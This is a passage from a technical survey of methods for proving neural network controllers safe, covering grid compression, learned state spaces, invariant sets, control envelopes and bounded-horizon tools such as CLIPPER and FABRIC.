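Majumdar and colleagues train a neural network to replace the transition table. For each cell and command, the network predicts the box of possible next cells. Its predictions contain errors, so the program compares them with the original table for every cell-command pair and uses the errors to correct them. The corrected predictions include every transition in the table, so the method remains sound.

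This reduced the memory needed for controller design by a factor of 131,000 on average, and in tests, memory use did not grow with the number of state variables. Computing time still grows, because the program has to build the whole table on disk before it can train and check the network.

The correction can also add spurious transitions. With four variables, if an image covers three cells along every axis and the correction adds one cell on each side, the number of successors rises from 3⁴ = 81 to 5⁴ = 625.

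Majumdar and colleagues use a related method to compress the finished controller. They store a separate list of the cells where the compressed network would choose a wrong command, so the controller keeps its guarantee.

### Learning a smaller state space

In *MORALS*, Vieira and colleagues built compressed graphs that cover by far the most state variables. They applied the method to the humanoid robot, which has 67, and to a three-fingered robotic hand, which has 96. No grid could cover either system directly, since even two intervals per variable would give the humanoid more than 10^20 cells.

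Soundness does not survive this compression. Two different states of the humanoid can have the same compressed description even though one leads to standing and the other to a fall. If E is the compression and f is one step of the controlled robot, the image of a compressed cell z would have to contain

{E(f(x)) : E(x) is in z}.

The graph would also have to label z unsafe if z contains any unsafe full state. The compressed grid is small, so proving such bounds requires few queries, but each query has to cover a large, irregular set in 67 dimensions. Vieira and colleagues learn the motion from sample trajectories instead, so their graphs predict where the robot will end up but do not prove it.

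### Methods that avoid a grid

Song and colleagues use an invertible network to find invariant sets. The network keeps the number of variables the same, so it loses no information, unlike the compression in *MORALS*. Their method succeeded on systems with two, four and six state variables, and each final proof is a single query.

With two or four variables, the sets had between 4 and 150 percent of the volume the researchers had hoped for. With six, on a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically, they had only 0.016 to 0.025 percent. These sets are still fairly wide in some directions, but judging by the median figures, each fills only about 0.3 percent of the smallest box around it, so most combinations of individually acceptable values lie outside. A system that starts outside the set may still be safe, but the method gives no guarantee there, and it does not map all provably safe starts.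 The researchers also leave the check against a particular unsafe set as a separate step.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse proofs from control theory. They start from a control envelope, a rule specifying which commands are safe in each state. For cruise control, it might always permit full braking but permit acceleration only when the gap to the car ahead is large enough. Someone first has to prove that any controller obeying the envelope is safe for all time, usually using an invariant set. After that, one only needs to prove that the network chooses a permitted command in every state of that set.

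This check involves only the network, but the conditions are often nonlinear. Stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so a procedure called Mosaic encloses the curves between straight lines, splits the problem into linear queries, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact conditions.

On VerticalCAS, with the other aircraft in level flight, the method proved two of eight networks safe for all time in about 20 minutes each. It found the other six unsafe and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list all the regions where they break the rule. In one example, a network switches its instruction from climb to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. This need not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which covers only states that an encounter can reach from its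 start and relies on its own assumptions about pilots.

The method is not automatic, since each kind of plant needs its own envelope and proof. The dimension problem also remains, because the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of network inputs. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons.

Bounded-horizon tools handle more state variables because they follow a single set of states instead of covering the whole space. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues introduce in *Closing the Loop*, verified a cruise controller with six variables for 50 steps in half a second. It also computed 20 steps for an airplane with 12 variables in 15 seconds, although the airplane's controller violates its requirement. The starting sets are often narrow, and six of the airplane's variables start at exactly zero.

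Factors other than the number of variables also limit these tools. CLIPPER handled the airplane but failed on the docking spacecraft, which has only four variables.

Besides being limited to a fixed number of steps, the tools lack an easy way to work backwards. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) explains that grid methods naturally support backward analysis but need a lot of computation in high dimensions, while methods that propagate sets forward scale better but are not naturally suited to backward analysis. The paper's new algorithms compute backward sets for neural feedback systems, but they also cover a fixed number of steps.
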